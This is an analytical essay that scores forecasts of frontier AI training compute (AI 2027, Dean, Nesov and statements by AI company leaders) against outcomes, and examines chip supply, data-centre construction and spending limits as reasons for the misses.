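In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems start doing AI research themselves and reach superintelligence within three years. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In the passage for late 2025, OpenBrain's newest public model, Agent-0, took 10^27 FLOP to train, compared with 2×10^25 for GPT-4. The company is also building data centres that will let it train a model with 10^28 FLOP.

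The scenario is fiction, but its authors backed it with a detailed hardware forecast. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many AI chips the world could make, starting from the performance of a given area of chip and the total area that factories would produce. He expected performance per area to rise by a factor of 1.35 a year. For the quantity of chips, he judged that the limits would be advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the fast memory itself. He expected makers of both to double their production lines each year, then reduced this to growth of about 1.65 times because newer designs are harder to make. Together, the two factors give 2.25 times a year:

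1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million were sold through 2025. The forecast was too low by 0.05 orders of magnitude, a smaller error than in most estimates of the compute used in a single finished training run.

Dean then projected who would use the chips, putting OpenAI at about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. He expected the leading company's share of the world total to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. Its computing power would then grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, reaching about 850,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 1.6 million by the end of the year. A 10^27 FLOP training run lasting 100 days takes around 290,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. To release Agent-0 in December 2025, OpenBrain would have had to use about a third of its chips for one run that summer.

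Those chips would also have had to be at one site, or at sites the company could link. In the summer of 2025 only New Carlisle had 300,000 H100-equivalents, and it had just reached that number. The largest site listed for OpenAI's use that spring, Microsoft's Project Osmium, had 150,000 and would have needed 193 days to reach 10^27. Releasing a model above 10^27 by December was physically possible, but only with few delays and little other use of the machines.

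The largest known training run by the end of 2025 was Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, so the compute forecast in *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of about two. Its date was about five months early if Mythos 5 reached the forecast amount of compute and eight months early if Astra did. If neither did, it was at least nine months early as of October 2026.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rates growth in computing power as mostly on pace, with a possible exception for the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but it was extremely uncertain because of secrecy about training compute.

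That guess is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which are both more than twice the 2×10^26 FLOP estimated from GPT-4.5's cost. Either GPT-4.5 was larger than its cost implies, or the AI Futures Project did not count xAI among the leading companies, or one of the estimates is wrong. Nobody involved claims to know of a run that reached 10^27 FLOP that year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also scored the speed of progress, with 100% meaning that events kept up with the scenario. Its main averages were between 58% and 66%. The average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%, but the authors considered it a worse indicator. They expected growth in training compute to slow further.

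The timing of the 10^27 threshold is fairly consistent with this. The scenario had it crossed by the end of 2025, about nine months after the scenario was published. Mythos 5 came out 14 months after publication and Astra 17. The largest training run therefore advanced at about 64% of the scenario's pace if Mythos 5 was the first model above 10^27, or 53% if Astra was. But chip production ran slightly ahead of Dean's forecast, so a worldwide chip shortage can't explain the slower pace.

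Traders overrated the claim. In October 2025, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* showed a 57% chance of a public model above 10^27 FLOP by the end of the year. With less than three months left, Epoch AI's largest estimate of any model's training compute was half that. Some observers suggested that xAI had already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer called the claim dubious. If the market resolves "no", the 57% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In February 2026, after the deadline, Manifold still showed 28%, and the market's creator had asked traders for evidence on whether such a model already existed.

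The next step in the scenario was 10^28 FLOP. Dean, discussing the forecast with readers, said an early version of a later model, Agent-2, would reach that size in late 2026. That date has not passed, but the capacity of the sites being built makes it very unlikely that the forecast will be met. Colossus 2, at its expected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need 263 days to complete the run in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI did not expect it to reach that capacity before July. With 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, the run would take 150 days and end in late November, leaving a month for testing and release.

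### Abilene and the wait until 2027

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, paid more attention to individual sites. In *Slowdown After 2028*, which he posted around the start of May 2025, he expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the GB200) in 2026. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 400,000 of them running for three and a half months perform

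400,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 9.2×10^6 seconds = 3.7×10^27 FLOP

and 500,000 perform 4.6×10^27. Nesov rounded this to about 4×10^27. He put the cost of the site at $22 billion to $28 billion, based on $4 million for each rack of 72 chips.

This was a forecast of what the site could do. In July 2025 Nesov came closer to forecasting a run, with three months of pretraining at Abilene followed by three months of reinforcement learning. He expected chip utilisation during reinforcement learning to be only a third to a quarter of that in pretraining, so the second three months would add much less compute. He estimated the total at 4×10^27 to 8×10^27 FLOP and thought such a model might be fully trained in early 2027.

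By late May 2026 Abilene had 510,000 H100-equivalents, about half the capacity of the 400,000 chips Nesov described, and Epoch AI expected the other half by November. If OpenAI waited for the full site and then trained for six months, it would finish around May 2027, somewhat later than Nesov suggested. It could also start earlier on part of the site. Jensen Huang said in an undated remark that OpenAI's next run will use 400,000 GPUs, the same number as in Nesov's cluster. Nesov's forecast can't be scored until 2027.

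The parts of Nesov's reasoning about the cluster and its use have already proved right. In the spring of 2025 he noted that only about 100,000 GB200-class chips would go into a single training system that year. Abilene reached the equivalent of 100,000 such chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, on 24 December 2025 and was still that size in late March 2026. Brockman has said that OpenAI used slightly more than 100,000 chips for Astra. If Sam Altman was talking about Astra when he described a run at Abilene on 12 March, OpenAI was training it on nearly the whole site as it then stood.

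In the spring of 2025, Nesov also predicted that no model would exceed 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic by late 2026, and thought more than 4×10^28 very unlikely by late 2027. The first limit has held so far, but it is five or six times the top of Astra's likely range, so this is weak evidence of his accuracy. Unlike Dean, Nesov treated 10^28 as the most that companies could manage by late 2026. A year later he put the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3×10^27 and those of 2027 at about 6×10^27, and still expected the first run on an Abilene-sized system in 2027.

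For 2028, Nesov described a $140 billion training system with a peak speed of 1.5×10^22 FLOP/s, which could train a model with 5×10^28 FLOP. It would equal 15 million H100s, 1.5 times Aschenbrenner's figure for that year and four times the largest site that Epoch AI expects in January 2028. Nesov called the cost borderline plausible, so the system was near the limit of what companies might afford.

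In the autumn of 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, because a company that tried it sooner would tie up too many of the chips it needed for users and experiments. He also calculated that a developer would need a tenfold increase in computing power each year to release a model every two years that was a hundred times larger than the last, which he considered unrealistic. He thought a release every three years might be feasible, since it would require nearly a fivefold annual increase.

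A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 in three years would have meant an OpenAI model of about 2×10^27 FLOP in March 2026. Astra came out six months later, with 29 to 86 times GPT-4's estimated compute. OpenAI therefore fell slightly short of the pace that You considered ambitious.

You's forecast of 2027 may prove too cautious. If pretraining alone took Astra past 10^27, his forecast was four months late, and if it did so for Mythos 5, his forecast was about seven months late. But passing 10^27 in pretraining alone is harder than passing it in total training compute, and any reinforcement learning in Astra's uncertain total would not count towards his forecast. He also had an advantage over *AI 2027* because he spoke half a year later and already knew that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

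## What company leaders said they would train

Company leaders knew things that outside forecasters had to guess, such as how many chips they had ordered and which models were already training. They also had reasons to exaggerate, since most were raising money and competing for staff. Elon Musk's forecast was close to correct for a run about to start on a cluster that xAI was already building. Forecasts of later or larger runs were mostly too high, by factors of about six to about two hundred.

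The table records separately whether a promised run came late, was smaller than promised, or never produced a public model. Sizes are in FLOP, converted where necessary from the multiples or dollar amounts the speakers gave. Errors are in orders of magnitude unless they concern a date.

| Speaker and date | Claim | What it implied | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2023 | "Claude-Next" within 18 months | About 10^25 FLOP by October 2024 | Up to 3.6×10^25 | 0.6 too low |
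| Suleyman, September 2023 | Inflection's models "100x larger" in 18 months | 2.1×10^27 FLOP by March 2025 | 10^25 | 2.3 too high; no such run is known |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | Models "1,000x larger" in three years | 2.1×10^28 FLOP by September 2026 | 6×10^26 to 1.8×10^27, if Astra was the largest | 1.1 to 1.5 too high |
| Amodei, September 2023 | "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025 | 1.2×10^27 to 10^28 FLOP | About $490 million | 0.8 to 1.3 too high in cost |
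| Musk, July 2024 | "Grok 3 end of year" | Release by 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | Seven weeks late |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Llama 4 needs "almost 10x more" compute | Up to 3.8×10^26 FLOP | 5.2×10^25 for Behemoth | 0.9 too high, and no known release |
| Musk, 2025 | Grok 5 by the end of the year | Release by 31 December 2025 | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | At least ten months late |
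| Altman, August 2025 | GPT-6 to come faster than GPT-5 had | Release before 2028 | 3 September 2026 | None |

### Musk's dates for Grok 3 and Grok 5

On 1 July 2024 Musk posted "Grok 3 end of year after training on 100k H100s", as reproduced in Neowin's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 due in August* (2024). This forecast is unusually easy to score because it gives a date and a number of chips. A 100-day run on that many H100s would have used only about 0.1 orders of magnitude less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for the finished model. Grok 3 came out 48 days late.

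The size of the run accounts for most of the delay. Musk had announced by 22 July that training had begun at the Memphis site, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024). But Fortune (2024) reported that the full cluster came online only in early September, after 122 days of work. A run of Grok 3's estimated size started then would have lasted until 13 January. xAI may have finished sooner by training on part of the cluster over the summer, or by adding some of the 100,000 more chips Musk planned. Even so, a December release would have left almost no time for testing.

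Musk had already moved Grok 2 from May to August. A forecaster who expected the same three-month slip for Grok 3 would have predicted the end of March 2025, which was six weeks too late. Musk's own date was too early by slightly more than that.

Grok 5 has slipped much further. xAI first planned to launch it by the end of 2025. By the time R&D World described the model, the rumoured date was the first quarter of 2026. The next target was the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) quotes Musk's prediction on 10 November 2026 that Grok 5 would surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". If he meant a release in January or February 2027, Grok 5 would be 12 or 13 months later than first planned.

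Musk has described the size of Grok 5 in parameters, which can't be converted precisely into training compute. In November 2025 he told the investor Ron Baron that it would have 6 trillion, compared with 3 trillion for Grok 3 and Grok 4. If Grok 5 used the same share of its parameters for each token as Grok 3 and trained on the same amount of data, its training would take twice as much compute, or about 9×10^26 FLOP. With twice the data as well, the total would be 1.8×10^27, so Musk's figure is compatible with a model on either side of the 10^27 threshold.

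A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the latest part of the delay. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has linked Grok 5 to its Colossus 2 site in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, CometAPI reports. On 31 October 2026 Musk described two buildings there, each with 220,000 GB300s (Nvidia Blackwell chips) set up for training. One building could perform 10^27 operations in 53 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* notes that the chip counts come only from Musk's posts, and he did not say when the two buildings started work.

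### Llama 4 Behemoth

On 31 July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's quarterly earnings call that the compute needed to train Llama 4 would probably be "almost 10x more than what we used to train Llama 3" (Fortune, 2024). The usual warning that actual results might differ materially preceded the executives' remarks (Meta, 2024).

To score the forecast, one needs a starting size and a finished model. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so ten times as much is 3.8×10^26. The largest Llama 4 model that Meta announced was Behemoth, which used 288 billion parameters for each token and was to train on about 30 trillion tokens:

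6 × 288×10^9 × 30×10^12 = 5.2×10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's preliminary estimate. The increase over Llama 3 was therefore a factor of 1.4 instead of almost 10. The forecast was 7.3 times the estimate, an error of 0.86 orders of magnitude.

Zuckerberg described the newly released Llama 3 model as "already competitive with the most advanced models", which fits the 405-billion-parameter version much better than the next-largest, with 70 billion parameters. Investors would have had little reason to think he meant the smaller one. If he did, the forecast would look very accurate. Epoch AI puts the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.3×10^24 FLOP, and ten times that is 6.3×10^25, within 0.1 orders of magnitude of the figure for Behemoth.

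Epoch AI made its estimate while Meta was still training Behemoth, so the final total could be higher, but it is unlikely to be high enough to make the forecast correct. By the same formula, a model of Behemoth's size would need to train on 220 trillion tokens to reach 3.8×10^26 FLOP, more than seven times the amount Meta had announced.

Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 but only previewed Behemoth. It then postponed Behemoth's release and is not known to have released it since. The Decoder had reported after the earnings call that Meta promised Llama 4 in 2025, and Meta kept that promise only with the smaller models. Behemoth's training run, the largest of the three, was smaller than forecast. Without a public release, it would not have counted as a crossing even if it had passed 10^26 FLOP.

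The forecast was also physically realistic. Meta was one of the companies competing to build clusters of 100,000 H100s, and one such cluster could have finished the run in 110 days. Zuckerberg told the same investors that he would "rather risk building capacity before it is needed".

### Suleyman's "100x" and "1,000x"

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and later ran Inflection AI. In a September 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he predicted that companies would train models "1,000x larger than they currently are in the next three years". He said Inflection would use "the compute that we have" to train models "100x larger than the current frontier models in the next 18 months".

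"Larger" could refer to parameters or to training compute, and Suleyman did not say which. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, took it to mean the training run when he asked about one "10x or 100x larger" than GPT-4's, and Suleyman did not correct him. If he meant compute, Inflection was going to use 2.1×10^27 FLOP by March 2025. Its largest known models, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, used about 10^25 each, roughly 200 times less. Wiblin's lower figure, ten times GPT-4's compute, would still have been 21 times too high.

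Inflection did not have the money for the larger run. Performing 2.1×10^27 operations over the entire 18 months would take about 110,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, or about 63,000 in 8-bit arithmetic at 35%. Patel and Nishball estimated that the servers for 100,000 H100s would cost more than $4 billion. Wiblin said in his introduction that Inflection had raised over $1 billion. Suleyman knew how much computing power his company had, so either he was exaggerating or he meant something other than training compute. He left for Microsoft in March 2024, a year before the deadline, and the planned run is not known to have taken place.

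The industry forecast was closer but still much too high. Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023) reported it on 10 September 2023, and the three years ended at about the time OpenAI released Astra. A thousand times GPT-4's training compute is 2.1×10^28 FLOP, which is 12 to 35 times Astra's likely total.

In the same interview, Suleyman was far more cautious about spending. He thought a single run costing $10 billion was "five years away, at least", because he could not see how to spend that much in six months of training. That forecast runs to September 2028 and has held so far. His two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because at Grok 4's price of about 10^18 operations per dollar, a run a thousand times GPT-4's size would cost $21 billion, about twice the budget he thought was out of reach.

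In a 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, summarised on the page *Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman predicted another thousandfold increase by the end of 2028, this time in "effective compute", which normally counts better algorithms as extra operations. Checking his forecast against training compute would require agreeing on how much the algorithms improved.

### Forecasts in dollars

Anthropic also described its early plans partly in dollars. In the spring of 2023 it was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, and TechCrunch obtained its pitch deck. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reports that the company planned to spend a billion dollars over the following 18 months building "Claude-next". The model was to be ten times more capable than the best AI of the time, though there was no agreed unit for measuring capability.

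In the deck, Anthropic also estimated the compute needed at about 10^25 FLOP. Press coverage called this several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models had used, but GPT-4, released three weeks earlier, had used twice as much. Anthropic's forecast to investors proved too cautious. The company met the target early with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, at 1.6×10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's low-precision estimate, and went further with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, at 3.6×10^25.

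The billion dollars can't have been the price of one run of that size. GPT-4's rough cost of $50 million implies about 4×10^17 operations per dollar. At that rate, $1 billion buys 4×10^26 FLOP, or 40 times the amount in the deck. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch as describing "a billion dollars in spending over the next 18 months", which could include staff, experiments and other models. Anyone who had converted the $1 billion into training compute would have expected a run to pass 10^26 FLOP by October 2024.

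Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made several dollar forecasts over the next year and a half. The conversions below use GPT-4's price for the lower end and Grok 4's for the upper end. "Several billion" and "a few billion" count as at least $3 billion.

| Date | Forecast | Implied FLOP | Outcome | Error in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About $1 billion in 2024 | 4×10^26 to 10^27 | Grok 3, about $460 million | 0.3 too high |
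| September 2023 | Several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | 1.2×10^27 to 10^28 | Grok 4, about $490 million | 0.8 to 1.3 too high |
| April 2024 | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | 2×10^27 to 10^28 | Grok 4 for 2025 | 1.0 to 1.3 too high for 2025 |
| Mid-2024 | $10 billion to $100 billion by 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027 | 4×10^27 to 10^29 | Not yet due | None yet |
| November 2024 | A few billion in 2025 | At least 1.2×10^27 | Grok 4 | At least 0.8 too high |
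| November 2024 | Perhaps above $10 billion in 2026 | At least 4×10^27 | Not yet due | None yet |

The two forecasts from 2023 come from Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, a transcript published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Amodei expected models costing around $1 billion "from multiple players" in 2024. Counting Grok 3 in the first row favors his forecast, because xAI did not release the model until 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and its estimated 3.8×10^25 FLOP would have cost between $40 million and $90 million at these prices.

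The dates his forecasts implied for the two thresholds were much more accurate than his cost estimates. His forecast of a billion-dollar run in 2024 implied passing 10^26 that year, and Grok 3 passed it seven weeks into 2025. His forecast of several billion dollars for 2025 implied passing 10^27 that year, which was five months too early if Mythos 5 crossed that threshold and eight months too early if Astra did. A forecast can be wrong about the size of a very large run by a factor of ten and still give roughly the right date for a much lower threshold.

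In the spring of 2024 Amodei told the journalist Ezra Klein that the models then in training, due "later this year or early next year", cost closer to $1 billion, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic's main new models in that period cost much less. Amodei later said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $30 million, either would have cost about a thirtieth of the figure he gave Klein. He may have been thinking of rivals' models, or of a larger Claude model that Anthropic did not release in that period.

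Amodei did not always distinguish the cost of a model from the cost of a cluster. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* quotes his mid-2024 forecast as one of training costs. In November 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman a sequence of figures that started with models at "roughly $1 billion scale" and ended with $100 billion clusters by 2027. Data Center Dynamics reported the whole sequence as a forecast about data centres.

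His forecast to Fridman was accurate for 2025 and 2026 if it is read as being about clusters. At Nesov's price of $4 million per rack of 72 chips, the roughly 100,000 chips at Abilene at the end of 2025 cost about $5.6 billion. By late May 2026 the site had the equivalent of about 204,000 such chips, worth $11 billion. A training run uses only part of the hardware's working life, so a $5.6 billion cluster can produce a model that costs less than $1 billion.

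Anthropic's finances rule out the largest figures for its own 2025 runs. The company was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash that year than it took in, according to Fortune, and had revenue of $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies. Together these figures suggest spending of about $7.4 billion on everything from salaries to answering customers' questions, which is too little for a $10 billion run. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* cites a leaked figure of $4.1 billion for all of Anthropic's training in 2025, which, if correct, rules out even a $5 billion run. But in early 2025 Amodei was still telling an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, about $10 billion models, "which now we're getting to".

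### What Altman did and did not promise

Sam Altman's traceable statements about OpenAI's next models include no figures for training compute. The most useful came in early February 2025, when he told an audience in Tokyo that GPT-3 and GPT-4 belonged to the era of pretraining, while GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later, and it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Altman's remark gave some warning to forecasters who still expected GPT-5 to be a hundred times larger than GPT-4, though he did not say that the new model would be smaller.

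In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, Altman said that the wait for GPT-6 would be shorter than the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 came out 13 months after GPT-5, so the forecast was right, though any release by the end of 2027 would have met it.

In March 2026, Altman spoke about the run at Abilene but gave neither a release date nor a size, so his remark can't be scored against either threshold. Forecasters could still learn from it that a large run was under way at a site whose chips outsiders could count.

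### Private knowledge and the incentive to impress

Private knowledge helped most when a leader described hardware that was nearly ready. Musk made his promise about Grok 3 two months before the full cluster came online, and he was right about its size. Insiders had no obvious advantage in forecasting further ahead. Epoch AI used public data to forecast $380 million for the start of 2025, which was much closer than the several billion that Amodei, eight months later, forecast for that year.

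A chief executive also has inside information about only one company. Amodei said he was guessing when he told Fridman that most leading developers were at the billion-dollar scale, "plus or minus a factor of three", which is a range of about $330 million to $3 billion. Grok 3's estimated cost falls within that range, and GPT-4.5's is probably below it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three months after the interview, cost about a tenth of the lower bound.

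Most of the errors in size were in the direction that would attract investors. This is weak evidence of deliberate exaggeration, because a leader who sincerely believed in rapid scaling would have made the same errors. The strongest evidence of exaggeration is Suleyman's claim about Inflection, which was inconsistent with the company's own resources. Zuckerberg's forecast is more ambiguous, because he qualified it with "likely" and Meta may have changed its plans after he spoke. Anthropic's deck is evidence against exaggeration, since a company trying to inflate its plans would be unlikely to choose a compute figure below GPT-4's.

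Leaders who talked about enormous growth were not always willing to pay for it in advance. In February 2026 Amodei explained why he would not buy computing power on the assumption that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. Data centres take one to two years to build or reserve, and the company would go bankrupt if it bought for tenfold growth and revenue grew only fivefold, he said in remarks reported by Fortune (2026). He may have been too cautious about 2026. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and would finish the year at 11 times its 2025 revenue even if the last quarter only matched the third. But third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than the second quarter's, a pace of slightly less than fivefold a year, which is the growth rate he was worried about.

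## Construction limits and money as explanations of the misses

Amodei's fear of overbuying is an example of a capital limit, where chips are available but a company cannot or will not pay for them. Under a construction limit, the company has committed the money but the chips, power or buildings arrive late. Forecasters who overlooked construction limits would predict dates that were too early. Those who misjudged how much companies would spend could be too early or too late.

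A shortage of chips in 2023 probably explains much of why training runs passed 10^26 FLOP later than the trend lines implied. For 10^27 FLOP, late construction accounts for at most two or three months of the delay, plus whatever time companies lost to faults on new hardware. Lack of money explains very little of it.

| Period | Hardware | Money | Limit the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chips, memory and packaging all scarce | Plentiful at the largest companies, short at AI start-ups | Construction for the industry, capital for start-ups |
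| 2024 | First cluster of 100,000 H100s opens in September, sooner than analysts required | Enough for clusters costing over $4 billion | Construction until September |
| 2025 | Chip output still limited, but several sites large enough for 10^27 FLOP | A run of that size costs about a fifteenth of OpenAI's yearly compute bill | Construction for total capacity, neither for one large run |
| 2026 | Sites with power scarce | Lenders willing to finance most of a large expansion | Construction for total capacity, neither for one large run |

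The 2022 tournament forecasts missed because of money, but in the opposite direction from Amodei's. Several teams wrongly thought spending had stalled, so they predicted runs that were too small. Slow construction can't explain that error, because it would have made the actual runs smaller.

### The chip shortage of 2023

In 2023 buyers wanted more AI chips than manufacturers could supply. Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and a logic chip that does the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, all three have been in tight supply since 2023.

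Manufacturers expanded chip packaging quickly, but the shortage persisted because demand was growing at least as fast. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on trade estimates. These put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* reports that TSMC had said capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand. The midpoints of the estimates grew by factors of 2.6 and 1.9, so TSMC roughly kept to its plan.

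The line extended from GPT-4 at fourfold annual growth crosses the first threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in late April 2024. To meet that date with 100 days for training and three months for testing, a developer would have needed about 29,000 working H100s by around 20 October 2023. Packaging capacity was then less than half of what it would be at the end of 2024.

The largest H100 training run that a developer disclosed from this period fell short of that. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train the biggest Llama 3.1 model, which took 72 days and 27 megawatts of power by Epoch AI's account. At 40% utilisation, the same cluster would have needed 181 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The example shows that one of the richest buyers had not yet used enough H100s on one model, but it doesn't prove that Meta lacked chips, because the company may have owned many more than it used for this run.

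Smaller companies also lacked money. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The servers for 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion, more than nine times as much. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of only $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. Neither could have paid for such a cluster out of its own income, so they depended on investors and on partners such as Microsoft and Amazon, which could afford it.

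For the industry overall, the evidence from 2023 favours a construction limit, because buyers were waiting for chips. A start-up without a rich partner would have run into a lack of money first. Suleyman's promise that Inflection would train a model a hundred times larger than the frontier models of the time was unrealistic given both limits.

### How quickly xAI built Colossus

By the autumn of 2024, the shortage no longer prevented a training run of 10^26 FLOP. xAI had assembled 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days.

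| Date | Stage | Days since work began |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 May 2024 | Work begins | 0 |
| 1 July 2024 | Musk says Grok 3 will train on 100,000 H100s | 59 |
| By 22 July 2024 | Training begins on part of the cluster | 80 |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100s in operation | 122 |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 H100-equivalents in operation; Grok 3 released | 290 |

The full cluster was running 63 days after Musk's post, four months ahead of Patel and Nishball's deadline. After Grok 3's release, a commenter on an online forum said this data-centre scaling was faster than any prediction they had heard.

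The remark is about the 200,000 chips that xAI said it had by then, not the number that trained Grok 3. Another forum member pointed out that xAI took 92 days to add the second 100,000, so those chips could not have been ready before early December, and pretraining was over by January. The same person argued that building in three months instead of six mainly helps a company catch up with its rivals, and that getting ahead of them takes more money and better chips. That fits xAI's case, since building quickly got it a cluster a few months sooner, but other companies were also planning clusters of that size.

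xAI also found a way around the local electricity grid, which could not supply so much hardware. It brought in mobile generators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. By June 2025 Colossus drew 280 megawatts and contained more than $7 billion of hardware, compared with $200 million for the most expensive cluster three years earlier. A company that had waited for a grid connection might have taken much longer with the same chips.

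Other sites grew more slowly. Epoch AI's records for a data centre in Denton, Texas, run by the chip-rental company CoreWeave, begin in December 2024, when the site had no working capacity. It reached 7,800 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2025, 40,000 at the end of the year and 130,000 in February 2026. These dates don't show whether CoreWeave had planned to go faster. But a forecaster who allowed four months for 100,000 chips, based on Colossus, would have been much too optimistic about Denton.

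### What went wrong while OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

Even when the chips arrive on time, a company can lose months getting them to work together. In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded discussion in which members of the GPT-4.5 team described the experience. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the recording, the team had begun the project about two years earlier, knowing that a large new cluster was coming. They then spent about a year preparing, including several large trial runs, before starting the main one.

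The software that trained GPT-4 was not adequate for the new model, partly because the team had to spread the run over several clusters. The chips were also less reliable than they later became. A new generation of hardware fails often at first, and the failure rate drops only once engineers understand the causes. Planners who assume the later, lower rate will therefore overestimate how much of the cluster is available at the start.

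The team knew about some of the problems before the launch but chose not to wait until they had solved them all. One fault was easy to dismiss because it caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the correct one received the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, in code that few other users run. Fixing it removed several symptoms that had seemed unrelated.

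These problems greatly affected the schedule. In the account that Lockwood quotes, the status display at one stage showed that the run would take about two years, and this estimate shrank as the team improved the system during training. Finishing the run took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort.

The dates give a rough estimate of the time lost. If the project began around April 2023 and training started a year later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about ten months after training started. A 100-day run followed by three months of testing would have taken a little over six months, which leaves about four months for faults, a longer run or extra testing. The team was speaking loosely about dates, so the estimate could easily be off by several months. However, Patel and Nishball reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had only recently started training its next tier of model, which supports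 the timing.

Without those four months, GPT-4.5 might have come out in the autumn of 2024. If it exceeded 10^26 FLOP, as its cost suggests, the first model above that threshold would then have come out in the year that Rahman and colleagues forecast. The trend lines from GPT-4, which pointed to dates between March and July, would still have been too early.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes one participant in the discussion as saying "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". This seems to conflict with *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, which reports that Altman said the company was "out of GPUs" when it launched the model in February. They were probably talking about different uses of the chips. The research team had found that a lack of good training data was starting to limit the model, while Altman was struggling to meet demand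 from users. A shortage of chips for serving users doesn't imply that OpenAI lacked the chips for a larger training run.

### Chips and sites for a run of 10^27 operations

The trend lines from GPT-4 reach 10^27 FLOP between early August and late December 2025. As calculated earlier, xAI could have released a model of that size in mid-October if it had used all of Colossus 1 for the run from 17 February. Construction limits therefore explain about two and a half months of the error if the forecast date is early August, and none of it if the date is late December. With 8-bit arithmetic, the run would have taken 83 days rather than 145, and xAI could have released the model around 11 August.

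No known model above 10^27 FLOP appeared until June 2026 at the earliest, so most of the delay has another cause. Problems like those OpenAI had with GPT-4.5 could explain some of it. If they took four months to fix, xAI's possible release would move from mid-October 2025 to mid-February 2026. But xAI had already trained Grok 3 on the same type of chip at the same site, which should have exposed many of the early faults.

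OpenAI was in a harder position than xAI. It had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by Josh You's estimate in Transformer, and a 10^27 run would need at least 200,000. But those chips were spread over several sites, and Transformer described Colossus as probably the only data centre large enough. OpenAI could still have started a slower run at Microsoft's Project Osmium in March 2025 and released the model in December. It had also shown with GPT-4.5 that it could train across clusters, though with considerable difficulty.

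The industry's total chip supply was tighter than this suggests. Four companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) design most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. More factories for logic chips would not have helped much, because there was too little memory and packaging to turn the extra logic chips into finished AI chips.

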